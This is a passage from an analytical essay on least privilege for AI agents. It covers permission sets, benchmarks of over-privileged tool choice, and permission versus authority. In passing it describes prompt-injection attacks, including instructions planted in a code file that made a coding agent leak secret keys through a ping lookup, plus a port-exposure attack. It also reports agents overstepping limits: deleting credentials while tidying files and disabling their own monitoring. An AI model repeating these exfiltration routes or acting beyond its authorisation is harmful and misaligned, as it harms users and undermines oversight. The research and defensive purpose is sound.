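The grading script spells out its operations, while the English instructions people give the agent usually do not. This difference is smaller than it first appears.

Reading a script does not always reveal what it will do. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Linux updater for the game service Steam that deleted the old installation before replacing it. The script worked out the installation's location as it ran, but if a user started it in a certain way, that calculation failed and left the location blank. The command to delete everything inside the Steam folder then became a command to delete everything the user could delete, and several people lost their files.

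A widely used checking tool warns about the faulty line. But Lazarek and colleagues show that it also warns about a correct repair, and does not detect that another repair, which differs by one character, is certain to be wrong. They propose a better analyser that simulates every path through a script and determines what each command does from its documentation and from test runs. Even without any analysis, allowing the updater to write only to the Steam folder would have protected the user's files elsewhere when the location was blank.

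Still, the script's text, its input and the state of the machine determined what the updater would do. The users did not know that it would delete their files, but anyone could have found out by running a copy on a spare computer. This case illustrates the complaint that a least set of privileges exists but nobody knows it in time.

A user who tells an agent to "remove the old Steam installation" might or might not want it to delete saved games, settings and a desktop shortcut too. Examining the machine shows where those things are but not whether the user wants to keep them. A test run would show what the agent did that time, and another run might differ. Researchers have tried to derive permissions from such instructions, but this can work only if the instruction makes clear what the user wants.

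The English request "Summarise issue 745" names its object as clearly as a file name on a command line does. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent might open that issue, find that it depends on another one and summarise both to give a complete answer. The user may be grateful or may think the agent exceeded its task. This question cannot arise with cat, because the user opens every file the program will handle before it starts and nothing in those files can add to the list.

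An agent also combines roles that are separate in the cat example. There, the shell interprets the user's words and holds broad rights, while cat handles the contents of the files and needs almost no rights. In a typical agent, one model works out what the user meant, reads text that strangers wrote, and chooses which rights to use. Giving the model a narrow set of open files would protect the user from that text, but another component would then have to decide which files to open.

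Christodorescu and colleagues describe two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, that restore part of the separation by having the agent first write a program to carry out the task. Security tools can examine that program before it runs, as they would any other script, and it may well have a least set. But the model could have written a different program for the same request, with different needs, so the least set of the program it chose is not necessarily a least set for the request.

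## The argument that a language model has no fixed set of needs

If an agent writes a program before it acts, analysts can check that program, but only after someone has set the task. Until then, the model could write any of countless programs. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can settle an agent's permissions while designing it.

### The argument step by step

1. An ordinary application has a developer, who decides what it is for and chooses permissions to match.
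2. It also has code, which an analyst can inspect to check whether it needs those permissions.
3. An agent has no such developer. Its purpose comes from the user's request, and the user may know nothing about security.
4. An agent has no such code either. In the authors' words, "the LLM represents all possible programs at once", because a model can compute many different kinds of functions.
5. Nobody can therefore fix the right permissions before the user names a task.

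Christodorescu and colleagues easily write a policy for the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. They say this policy is "only known once the task is specified". They still call least-privilege access control a necessary part of any defence against prompt injection.

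Ibrahim and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Overlaying Governance* by looking at the agent's surroundings instead of its model. An agent asked to write tests for a new feature may open a design document on a shared drive, read it with a PDF reader, and pass the finished code to another agent that handles pull requests. Because agents find tools and other agents while they run, the system's boundary "cannot be specified at design time", and listing every allowed operation is infeasible. Ibrahim and Li would limit which resources an agent can reach, using the access rules an organisation already has.

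They also want least privilege, which they define as authority that is "explicitly delegated, limited, contextual, recursively controllable, and auditable". Authority could meet all five requirements and still be much broader than the task needs, so the definition can be applied whether or not a least set exists.

### Whether an agent lacks a developer and a program

The contrast with ordinary applications works well for a phone app but less well for shells and interpreters, whose developers also didn't know what tasks these programs would perform. The argument applies to any program that receives its tasks from outside, and language models are the broadest example so far.

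Agents do have developers, who set policies. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. The developers had mistakenly put ping on the list of commands that could run without approval. Ping checks whether another computer responds, and first has to look up that computer's address by name. Instructions planted in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the name, so the lookup delivered them to the attacker. The list failed because of one wrong entry, but the developers had written it before any user typed a request.

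A developer's policy may still be incomplete. Devin, another coding agent, had a tool that could open any port (a numbered channel for network connections) on its machine to the public. An attacker used it to expose all the agent's files. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest restricting the tool to a preset range of ports, but add that the safe range may depend on the request.

The claim about "all possible programs" is an exaggeration if taken literally. A language model is a fixed set of numbers that computes one function, from a text to the probabilities of what comes next. It can produce many different programs depending on the text, but what it needs depends on the task it is given. A model that could write a program to empty a mailbox does not need access to a mailbox to correct a spelling mistake.

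The claim does establish that studying the model won't reveal its needs. An analyst who examined every parameter would not find the repository that a user created last week. The software around the model is more informative, because the tools and credentials limit what the agent can do, whatever the model writes. An agent whose only tool reads a calendar cannot delete code. This limit is firm only if the list of tools is fixed, so Ibrahim and Li's point about agents that find new tools matters most here.

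### The union of all needs

A designer could treat an agent's supported tasks like separate runs of an ordinary program and grant the agent every privilege that any of them needs. Given a list of the tasks and their needs, that set of privileges is well defined.

In a worked example from Parkinson and colleagues, the user of the GitHub coding assistant maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. The assistant has about 40 tools, so counting each pairing of a tool with a repository as one permission gives 40 × 50 = 2,000 permissions. The true number is probably lower, since some tools may not act on a repository and the user may have fewer rights in someone else's repository. The issue summary needs only 2 of these permissions, and it uses none of the 16 × 50 = 800 that belong to the 16 tools that can write.

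Suppose the designer supports only issue summaries, for any of the 50 repositories. Each possible request needs two permissions that no other request needs, so the union has 100, and every summary runs with 98 permissions it does not need. None of the 100 allows writing, however, so a planted instruction could make the agent read private issues but not publish them through these tools. The union gives protection here because the list of supported tasks is short. If the designer keeps adding tasks until every tool has a use in every repository, the union reaches all 2,000 permissions and protects the user no better than the broad token.

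Adding a task can even produce a least set where a single task has none. Suppose one task needs either permission a or permission b. It has two minimal sets, {a} and {b}, and no least set. If the agent must also support a task that needs only a, then every set sufficient for both tasks contains a, and a alone is enough, so {a} is the least set.

Users of a fully general agent may ask for any operation on any resource. Like an interpreter that must run any script, the agent needs every permission, so its least set is the full set of permissions. The claim that such an agent has no least set is therefore false if taken literally.

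The union can also combine permissions that no single task uses together. One task may read code in a private repository, while another opens a pull request on a public one. An agent that holds both permissions can publish the private code, as in the attack that Invariant Labs staged. Parkinson and colleagues observe that this danger comes from the combination of permissions an agent holds, not from any single call. They conclude that no static set of permissions can achieve least privilege for a general-purpose agent.

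### Agents with narrow jobs

Many agents in use are not general-purpose. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents, and on a survey of practitioners working on 86 such systems. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a workflow its developers had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automated checks. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened.

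One of the interviewed teams built an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step, but not which steps to do. Someone who knows the business could list the records and rules that each step uses, much as Bishop did for a mail server. Each run involves a different patient, so the list would need an entry for "this patient's record", and the system would have to fill in the name each time.

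The evidence is about a year old and comes mostly from teams in the Americas and people in the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Teams limited their agents to short sequences of steps mainly to make them reliable, and often relied on the same restrictions for security. An agent with a narrow job can still have broad permissions. One team gave its agent the same access as the user it served, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

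The old method does work for agents like the insurance one, however. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends building such agents for this reason. It argues that sound design can secure agents built for a particular application, while securing general-purpose agents "remains out of reach with current capabilities". Because this advice is to avoid building general-purpose agents, it doesn't address the argument about them.

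### Needs that exist before anyone knows them

Another reply is that each task has definite needs, and nobody can list a general agent's needs in advance only because people learn them late. A draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), takes this view by treating the difficulty as one of prediction. It asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* goes further and holds that software can compute the permissions as soon as the task arrives.

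There is good evidence that an agent's needs can be tested once someone has fixed the task. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to test a code repository's written rules for coding agents, since these rules may require more access than the work does. The tester supplies a project, a request and a set of functional tests, then blocks the operation that a rule requires while leaving the rule visible to the agent. If the resulting program still passes, the task did not need that permission. The tests must cover everything the user wanted, so if the user asked the agent to publish a package, one of them must check for the published package.

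An administrator can test which permissions a backup program needs by removing one at a time. If the backup fails without a permission, the program almost certainly needs that permission. An agent may fail by chance even when it doesn't need the missing permission, so its successes are more informative than its failures.

Predicting what access a task needs before any run is harder. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark that asks models to work out a task's permissions before the work starts. Leading models withheld access that tasks needed and also granted access that tasks did not need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that the problem is not that models are too cautious or too permissive overall. Making a model stricter would not improve it much if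 it makes both mistakes.

Tu and Tu avoided the prediction problem by writing the tasks for their experiment. They gave each of 2,000 synthetic tasks a reviewed "sufficient-authority envelope", which scores how much of each of six kinds of authority the task requires. These kinds include writing data, running code and reading secrets. They then trained a small model to stay inside the envelopes. On 500 tasks held back from training, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%. This shows that a model can learn to use only the authority a task requires when someone has already decided what that is, but an agent's users rarely specify it in their requests.

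The reply from ignorance is less convincing for agents that discover subgoals as they work. Suppose a build fails because of a fault in one of 30 files. The repair requires permission to read and change only that file, but restricting the agent to it would reveal where the fault is. An agent that has to find the fault itself needs permission to read all 30 files to be certain of finding it.

The repair therefore has one least set of permissions for an agent that knows where the fault is and a larger one for an agent that must search. In practice, a user can grant only the larger set. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests authorising limited exploration first, because choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. The user would let the agent read the 30 files and later decide whether it may change one.

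Zhou and Zhang also give an example that more information would not settle. An agent has to prepare a report from approved records, and it can either process them locally or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose either plan would produce an accurate and complete report. The outside-service plan may need all its permissions, but the task does not, because the local plan works without some of them. A tool that computes the exact permissions for whichever plan the agent proposes will miss this. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent compare adequate plans and look first for one that fits the permissions it already has.

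Before the agent has chosen a plan, there is no fact about which permissions it will use. The reply from ignorance is right about things the agent finds out, such as the location of a fault, but it does not cover things still to be decided, such as which method the agent will use or what the user will count as finished.

### Limiting what the model can compute

In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose restricting the variety of programs inside a model. They start from the fact that a company usually offers every user the same model, with the same abilities, whatever the user needs. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or filtering its answers, leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They define privilege as "reachable internal computation", meaning the calculations a model can perform while it produces an answer.

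The system has three parts. A monitor collects signals about each request, such as how risky it looks or how uncertain the model is. An allocator uses these signals to choose a privilege setting, and an enforcer applies that setting inside the model. The aim is to keep the average setting as low as possible while the model still reaches a required level of performance.

The enforcer works on the model's weights, the tables of numbers that determine its output. It replaces a table W with a sum of much simpler tables in a fixed order, W₁ + W₂ + … + Wᵣ, which together approximate the original. At setting g, the model uses only the first g terms. A higher setting lets the model compute everything it could at a lower one, and the operator can restore the full sum at any time. Cutting terms from an ordinary model damages it badly, so Rauba and colleagues first trained the modified model using both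 the full sum and randomly chosen shorter sums.

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on small models. On a task of checking whether brackets balance, Pythia-1B became less accurate as the setting fell, and its accuracy fell most on the hardest examples. An allocator that began low and raised the setting when the model was uncertain met the same accuracy targets with less privilege on average, but it had to run the model more times. In another test, lowering the settings of selected parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B reduced its performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. They caution that clever prompts or further training may recover the suppressed abilities.

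This changes what counts as a privilege. An ordinary permission gives access to something outside the model, such as a repository, but here the privilege is an ability of the model itself. Limiting one does not necessarily limit the other. A model with all its abilities but no tools has no privileges in the usual sense, and a weakened model with the broad GitHub token can still delete a user's code.

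With a single dial, each setting includes the one before it, so if any setting reaches the required performance, the lowest one that does is the least set. There may be no least set when the operator adjusts parts of the model separately. Rauba and colleagues found many different arrangements that suppress the same subject, and there may not be one that leaves the model with less than all the others.

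The method suits cases where the danger comes from what a model knows, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is less promising for the coding assistant. Summarising an issue and leaking a private repository both require the model to read text, choose a tool and write a message, so an operator who suppressed the abilities needed for the leak would probably also stop the assistant from summarising issues.

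## Underspecified tasks and rival minimal sets

A general-purpose agent's needs become much more definite once a user names a task, but there may still be no single least set of permissions that meets them. Suppose the user writes "let the team know that issue 745 is done". The agent could comment on the issue in GitLab, where the team tracks its work, or post in the team's chat channel. Assume for now that the user would be equally happy with either.

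### One message, two minimal sets

The right to open issue 745 and comment on it counts here as a single permission, *comment*, and the right to post in the team's channel as another, *chat*. An agent with neither cannot tell anyone anything. The sets {comment}, {chat} and {comment, chat} are sufficient. Removing the only permission in {comment} or {chat} makes the task impossible, so both are minimal.

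A least set of permissions would have to be a subset of both minimal sets. The only such subset is the empty set, which is not sufficient, so this task has no least set.

An administrator who removes one permission at a time would find the same thing. If the agent loses *comment*, it uses the chat, and if it loses *chat*, it comments on the issue. Neither removal makes the agent fail, but it does fail when it has no permissions at all.

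This pattern can also make the results of an automated test misleading if, like *Aletheia*, the test removes one permission at a time. If a repository's rules for coding agents included both *comment* and *chat*, the test would flag each as unnecessary. Each finding would be correct on its own, but a maintainer who removed both permissions would leave the agent unable to do the task.

As with the backup that can go on either of two disks, everyone knows which sets are sufficient. The problem would not arise if the user named the means, as in Christodorescu and colleagues' example request, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", for which the least set is {comment}. The same person might word the request either way on different days and want the same thing.

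A designer could also avoid the problem by giving the agent only one tool, "notify the team". Permission to use that tool would then be the least set. But the tool itself needs permission to comment or to post, so its developer has made the choice that the user left open.

### Requests that leave the result open

In practice the user may prefer one message to the other. "The team" could mean the three people who worked on the issue or the forty in the channel. "Done" could mean that someone has written the fix or that customers have it. Some users would also expect the agent to close the issue, which requires another permission. Each reading has its own sufficient sets, so nobody can list those sets until someone chooses a reading.

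*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an informal request to tidy up a directory of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and one, named .env.old, was a backup of credentials. The researchers counted only the deletion of the two rubbish files as authorised. Four coding agents each kept a different selection of files, and three deleted the credentials. The researchers' reading is sensible for the credentials, but another user might have wanted the project's old notes deleted too, and the agent could not have learned this from the directory.

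Users rarely list what is off-limits, so agents have to infer it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has reported that some agents took routine instructions as permission for actions nobody intended.

### Several means to the same result

Even if the user specifies that everyone in the team must be able to read the news by noon, the agent can achieve this in more than one way. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of two valid plans, one of which needs a locally stored secret and the other a remote service. It defines a task's need as the family of all sets of permissions that allow at least one plan to succeed, and notes that this family "need not have a unique minimum". The definition works for any task, but it does not give an administrator one set to grant.

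Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often real lists of permissions leave a choice between minimal sets. Microsoft and Google publish tables showing which permissions allow a program to perform each operation on their online services. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface through which programs reach data such as mail, files and Teams messages. Xu built tasks by grouping operations on related resources, then computed the minimal sets of permissions for each task. Xu compared sets by the operations they allow, so a set sufficient for the task was minimal if no other sufficient set allowed only some of the same operations.

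Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on how the program signs in, had at least two minimal sets, compared with 3.2% of the comparable Google tasks. This difference fits with Google's more finely divided permissions. Xu generated the tasks from the tables instead of observing agents, so the percentages describe the permission lists and may not match how often an agent encounters such tasks.

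In one Microsoft task, a program has to list and create records of the access that users have granted to applications. Either of two permissions is enough. One covers the whole directory and allows 355 operations. The other covers only these records and allows 11, at least one of which the broader permission does not allow. Neither set of operations contains the other, so there is no least set. Most administrators would still choose the permission with 11 operations without much hesitation, so the choice can be easy even without a least set.

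Xu's tasks are exact lists of operations, so the rival sets arise only from how the vendor bundled operations into permissions. Any two rival sets both allow every operation in the task. The vendor could therefore offer a new permission that covers only the operations they share, which would be smaller than either set. Roles that carry more permissions than a job needs pose the same kind of problem.

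For the message about issue 745, by contrast, commenting and posting do not overlap, so dividing permissions more finely would not produce a set smaller than both.

### Success by degrees

Many tasks can also be done more or less well. Suppose the team has ten members. Six follow the issue and receive an email about each comment, eight read the channel, and four do both. Whether a set of permissions is sufficient depends on how many of them have to hear the news.

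| People who must hear | Minimal sets | Least set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | {comment} and {chat} | none |
| 7 or 8 | {chat} | {chat} |
| 9 or 10 | {comment, chat} | {comment, chat} |

The facts about the team are the same in every row. "The team" probably means all ten members, but many users would accept eight and tell the other two themselves. The minimal set of permissions is therefore definite only after someone sets a standard for completing the task, and a strict standard can require twice as many permissions as a relaxed one.

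Zhou and Zhang express this in general terms. They write Π_q(g) for the candidate plans that achieve goal g at quality threshold q, and A(π) for the permissions that plan π requires. Raising q can remove plans from Π_q(g), including the one that needs the fewest permissions, but can never add any. They want researchers to measure how quality changes with access across different plans, whereas most tests fix one plan and measure only how closely the permissions fit it.

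Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same tension as a trade-off between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting its access under least privilege. They note that an agent's policy has to resolve this trade-off each time.

*Permission Denied* (2026) offers a way to measure the trade-off for coding agents. Its framework, Boundary-Bench, runs an existing coding test while the operating system controls network access, file access, and the privileges of the agent's account. Each can be open, restricted or locked, and the agent does not know about the restrictions. The framework compares the agent's success and cost with those of an unrestricted run. Cost matters because an agent with less access may finish the same work but take many more steps.

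Such measurements show how much a restriction reduces an agent's performance, but not whether the reduction is acceptable. If locking the network reduces an agent's success rate from 80% to 75%, one organisation will accept the loss and another will not, and both could be right for their own work.

### "Less" needs weights

Adding a permission to a set always makes it larger, but comparing two sets that each contain a permission the other lacks requires some other measure, and there are several reasonable ones. Commenting on issue 745 and sending the chat message each take one permission, so counting permissions gives a tie. The comment stays on record, and anyone who can see the project can read it. The chat message reaches only the channel, but it interrupts everyone there.

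Xu gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A program that has to read a project's description can use either of two permissions. The BigQuery permission allows fewer operations, with 286 in 10 services compared with 565 in 27 for the other. But 144 of its operations change something, compared with 61 for the other. An administrator who worries about leaks might prefer the BigQuery permission, while one who worries about damage might prefer the other.

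Xu scored rival minimal sets on four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach, and whether they reach any administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, at least two of these measures ranked the two sets in opposite orders. The figure was 15.7% to 23.4% for Microsoft's two main sign-in modes.

A vendor's own privilege scale often does not rank rival sets either. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but in the same two modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of the rival pairs had the same level, including the pair whose permissions allow 355 and 11 operations. This is partly because the scale is coarse. About 61% of pairs in which one set plainly allowed more than the other also had the same level.

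Parkinson and colleagues describe a scheme that charges agents for privileges, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, added up over everything the agent holds above its baseline. Suppose an agent can find out who maintains a component either by reading four repositories or by posting a question in one. Reading totals 4 and posting totals 3, so posting has the lower total. If the weight for writing were 5, reading would have the lower total, even though the task and the repositories were the same.

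Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the cost is a number administrators set to make some actions harder to obtain than others, not an objective measure of how privileged an action is or an estimate of the likely loss. Their weights also ignore confidentiality, so reading a public file and reading a salary list have the same cost, and a separate limit has to address the risk from private data.

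### How tests decide what a task needs

Researchers who measure excess privilege have to settle these questions before they can score anything. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, the test mentioned earlier in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Its 544 simulated scenarios cover eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government services. Each scenario has a user's request, three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a service's request limit in a test environment. The lower-privilege tools change that environment's settings in the ordinary way, while the higher-privilege tools include an administrator's override that skips the usual checks.

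All six tools can do the job, but a lower-privilege tool fails the first time the agent calls it, with a temporary error such as a lost connection. It works if the agent tries again. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three lower-privilege ones.

Of the eleven models, Qwen3-8B did this most often, in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary failures had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and 35 after trying two. All of these models have newer successors, which may do better.

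Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce over-privileged tool choices. Training models to refuse harmful requests lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompting the agent to prefer tools with minimal permissions and to retry before escalating reduced over-privileged choices, but less so once tools began to fail. Training models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarding them for finishing with lower-privilege tools, worked better. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

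The results depend on how Yang and colleagues decided what was needed. They designed every tool to be sufficient, then had two language models check this from the tools' descriptions. Two human reviewers checked the remaining scenarios and discarded any in which a lower-privilege tool was insufficient or the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

If each tool counts as one permission, each of the six is sufficient alone, so every scenario has six minimal sets and no least set. The labels "lower" and "higher" therefore come from a judgement about what else each tool can do, not from the definition of a least set. That judgement is easy for an administrator's override, and an agent that turns to the override after one lost connection is behaving badly by almost any measure, so the finding is convincing. But the researchers removed the hard cases, so the test does not show how often real tasks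 offer such a clear contrast.

A similar test, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ranks tools and "skills" (packages of instructions for a kind of task) from 0 for observing to 4 for administrative or bulk actions. The right skill for a request is the lowest-ranked one that can complete it, and the researchers designed the test so that only one skill qualifies. Each of the ten models tested chose a higher-ranked skill than necessary, or gave no usable answer, for between 35.5% and 52.7% of requests. The paper reports that failure was especially severe when requests were incomplete, which is also when the researchers' chosen answer is most open to dispute.

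For sets of tools, Li and colleagues first minimise the highest rung and then the number of tools. They therefore choose one broad tool over two narrow ones on the same rung, even though the narrow pair might give access to less. Xu reports that reviewers agreed with 193 of 200 sampled labels in this test, and that most of the disagreements were about whether to use one coarse tool or several fine ones.

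Tu and Tu measure six kinds of authority separately instead of using one scale, and give each task an envelope that sets a limit on each kind. They score each action from 0 to 1 on every kind, including reaching outside the environment, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. A run's score on each kind is the highest score of any action in it, and anything above the task's envelope is excess. For example, if a task only asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, any write is excess because the task doesn't require it.

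Tu and Tu's training made safe success more common and reduced the share of runs with excess authority from 4.56% to 0.79%. They acknowledge that the envelopes, the six kinds of authority and the weights "encode judgments that may not be completely correct". They chose the weights in the training reward by hand and did not test very different ones.

An envelope can also be too permissive when there are rival minimal sets. Suppose the comment scores 0.6 for changing data and 0 for reaching outside, and the chat message scores 0.2 for changing data and 0.6 for reaching outside. An envelope that allows either message must allow scores up to 0.6 on both measures. It then also allows an agent to send both messages, or to take a single action that scores 0.6 on both, though neither route requires this. Any tighter envelope rules out one of the routes.

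Tu and Tu also ran ToolPrivBench on their own small model. Before training, it made over-privileged choices in 45.2% of scenarios, and a prompt about least privilege reduced this to 41.2%. Training barely changed the rate without the prompt (45.0%) but lowered the rate with it to 37.9%. Training on 400 more tasks, half in the style of ToolPrivBench, lowered the rates to 38.1% without the prompt and 26.7% with it.

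Tu and Tu suggest that the model had learned restraint but needed explicit instructions to apply it in an unfamiliar setting. The two tests also define excess differently. One measures authority beyond a task's written limits, while the other measures how readily a model gives up on tools that fail, so a model that has learned to meet one standard will not necessarily meet the other.

### Asking, accepting any minimal set, or weighing

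When a request leaves the result open, the natural response is to ask the user. "Shall I comment on the issue or post in the channel?" takes a few seconds to answer, and either answer gives the task a least set of permissions. But if the agent has to ask, the original request did not determine the permissions, so no system could have derived them from its words alone.

Asking the user works less well as a general rule, since the coding-agent users who approved 93% of permission prompts had probably stopped weighing many of them. Zhou and Zhang propose asking only when a step goes beyond what the user has already approved, or when an ambiguity affects whether the agent may act at all. They would also tell the user whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Xu similarly recommends showing the rival sets to whoever approves the grant. This is better than a prompt that reads "Allow access to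 chat?", since a user can approve that without learning that a comment would have been enough. But users can choose sensibly only if they understand the options, and few could say how a directory permission in Microsoft Graph differs from its rivals.

Another reply is to accept any minimal set. The agent may comment or post, and the system grants the permission for whichever the agent picks. The set can no longer be called "least", but this keeps most of what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from the principle, since the chosen route needs every permission in a minimal set. For the message about issue 745, this is probably good enough.

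Minimality is not a good enough standard when the minimal sets differ widely in what they allow. Xu found that a program can edit a message in a Teams channel with either of two minimal permission sets, one allowing 6 operations and the other 265. In 16.7% of the groups of rival sets that Xu compared for Google, and 27.5% of those in one of Microsoft's main modes, the widest set allowed more than ten times as many operations as the narrowest.

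Agents do not reliably choose the narrowest set of permissions, even when they choose a minimal one. Xu gave six models a mixture of minimal and larger sets and asked them to choose the one granting the least additional authority. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was no riskier than the chosen set on any of four measures and less risky on at least one.

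When the models chose only among minimal sets and saw just the permissions' names, they picked the set allowing the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. Telling them how many operations each set allowed raised this to 79.9%, so some of the poor choices came from missing information that a system could easily supply. However, these were multiple-choice questions, and an agent doing a real task has to write its own request for access.

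The remaining reply is to declare a weight for each permission and grant the sufficient set with the lowest total weight. This makes the choice predictable and lets an auditor check it afterwards. If all weights are positive, the chosen set is minimal, because removing an unneeded permission always lowers the total. If the task has a least set, that set has the lowest total under any positive weights, since every other sufficient set contains it and at least one more permission.

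If a task has several minimal sets, suitable weights can select any of them. For a minimal set M with n permissions, we can give each permission in M a weight of 1 and every other permission a weight of n + 1. Any other sufficient set must include a permission outside M, because no proper subset of M is sufficient, so its total weight is at least n + 1, while M's is n. The choice of weights therefore matters only when no least set exists, and then it entirely determines which minimal set is selected.

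If permissions are compared by weights, "least" means least according to whoever set the weights. That is acceptable if an organisation sets them openly and for reasons it can defend, as it does with spending limits. But adding up weights can miss dangerous combinations. With the weights that Parkinson and colleagues suggest, reading a private repository and writing to a public one totals 4, while writing to two private repositories totals 6, yet it is the first pair that lets an agent publish private code. Parkinson and colleagues therefore add a ceiling, a limit on combinations of access that no task may exceed, however low its total.

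## Permission and effective authority

Weights and ceilings apply to the permissions an agent holds. Other programs and people act on what the agent produces, so it can cause effects that none of its permissions cover. Least privilege limits damage only if limiting permissions also limits effects, so an agent with exactly the least set of permissions may still be able to do serious damage.

Saltzer and Schroeder's question of whether O'Hara could access file X covers who may change access to the file and who may change that authority, but every link in this chain is a permission. O'Hara could have none of these permissions and still get the file's contents if a colleague who may read it sends O'Hara a copy. A list of who may change which permissions would not reveal this. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar case, in which a person shows income details to a tax adviser but wants to stop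 the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems able to enforce such a limit were rare and their mechanisms incomplete.

### Authority without permission

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to objects it can access directly. Authority is every effect the program can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

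*Robust Composition*, Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, illustrates the difference between permission and authority with the Unix file that lists a system's users. Bob has no permission to write to this file. But he may send messages to Alice, who may write to the file and writes whatever he asks, so Bob has authority to write to it. The system records Bob's and Alice's permissions, but not that Alice does what Bob asks.

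Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, suggested on a mailing list that one new word could cover both permission and authority. Another member, Alan Karp, replied with the example of a file that contains a website's home page. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file, so someone who checked only permissions might think it was a safe place for secrets, but the server shows its contents to every visitor. Karp added that a program's authority changes when the programs it calls change their behaviour, even if its permissions stay the same. A team that starts deploying code automatically therefore gives more authority to every agent that can get code accepted, without changing any agent's permissions.

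The number of permissions an agent holds also depends on how its tools are packaged. An agent that can call "notify the team" holds one permission, while an agent that can comment and post directly holds two. If "notify the team" lets the agent choose the channel and passes on whatever it writes, both agents can send the same messages. Miller argues more generally that permission is relative to a frame of reference, whereas authority is invariant. Combining several operations in one tool can shorten the list of permissions without reducing what the agent can do.

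### The 2016 definitions

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of permission and authority for a small object-oriented programming language. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) restates them. An object can use another object only if it holds a reference to it. Its current permissions therefore cover itself, the objects it has stored references to, and any objects its running code refers to. Its current authority covers every object it could change by calling a method on an object it has permission to use.

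Koepe's example has four objects. Object a holds a number. Object b has a reference to a and a method that adds 1 to the number. Object c also has a reference to a, but its method does nothing. Object d has a reference only to b and calls b's method. Object b has both permission and authority over a, while c has only permission and d has only authority.

Miller disagrees about objects like c. In the *Permity* discussion, Miller wrote that permission never exceeds authority, and the thesis treats whatever a program eventually has permission to access as part of its eventual authority. The formal definition allows permission to exceed authority because it counts an object only if its contents change. It also leaves out reading, so Karp's visitors would have no authority over the home page they can see. Miller's broader sense is more useful for an agent that might leak private data.

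The 2016 paper defines four versions of permission and of authority, depending on which states of the program one considers:

- **Current** authority is what the object can affect now.
- **Eventual** authority is what it can affect in any state the actual program can reach.
- **Behavioural** authority is what it can affect in any state that fits a description of how the program behaves.
- **Topological** authority is what it can affect in any state that the language's basic rules allow, whatever the program's code does. Koepe appears to call this "maximal" authority.

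Writing these as sets gives

current ⊆ eventual ⊆ behavioural ⊆ topological,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Eventual authority is certain to lie inside behavioural authority only if the program really behaves as described.

Knowing the eventual authority would settle the question about O'Hara exactly, but Miller notes that nobody can calculate it in general because it depends on what programs will do. Topological authority is easy to calculate by tracing who can reach what. It is also safe to rely on, since anything outside it is also outside eventual authority, but using it means rejecting many harmless arrangements. Behavioural authority is a compromise that Miller calls "both safe and useful" because people using it never approve a dangerous arrangement and can often recognise an acceptable one.

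### The confused deputy

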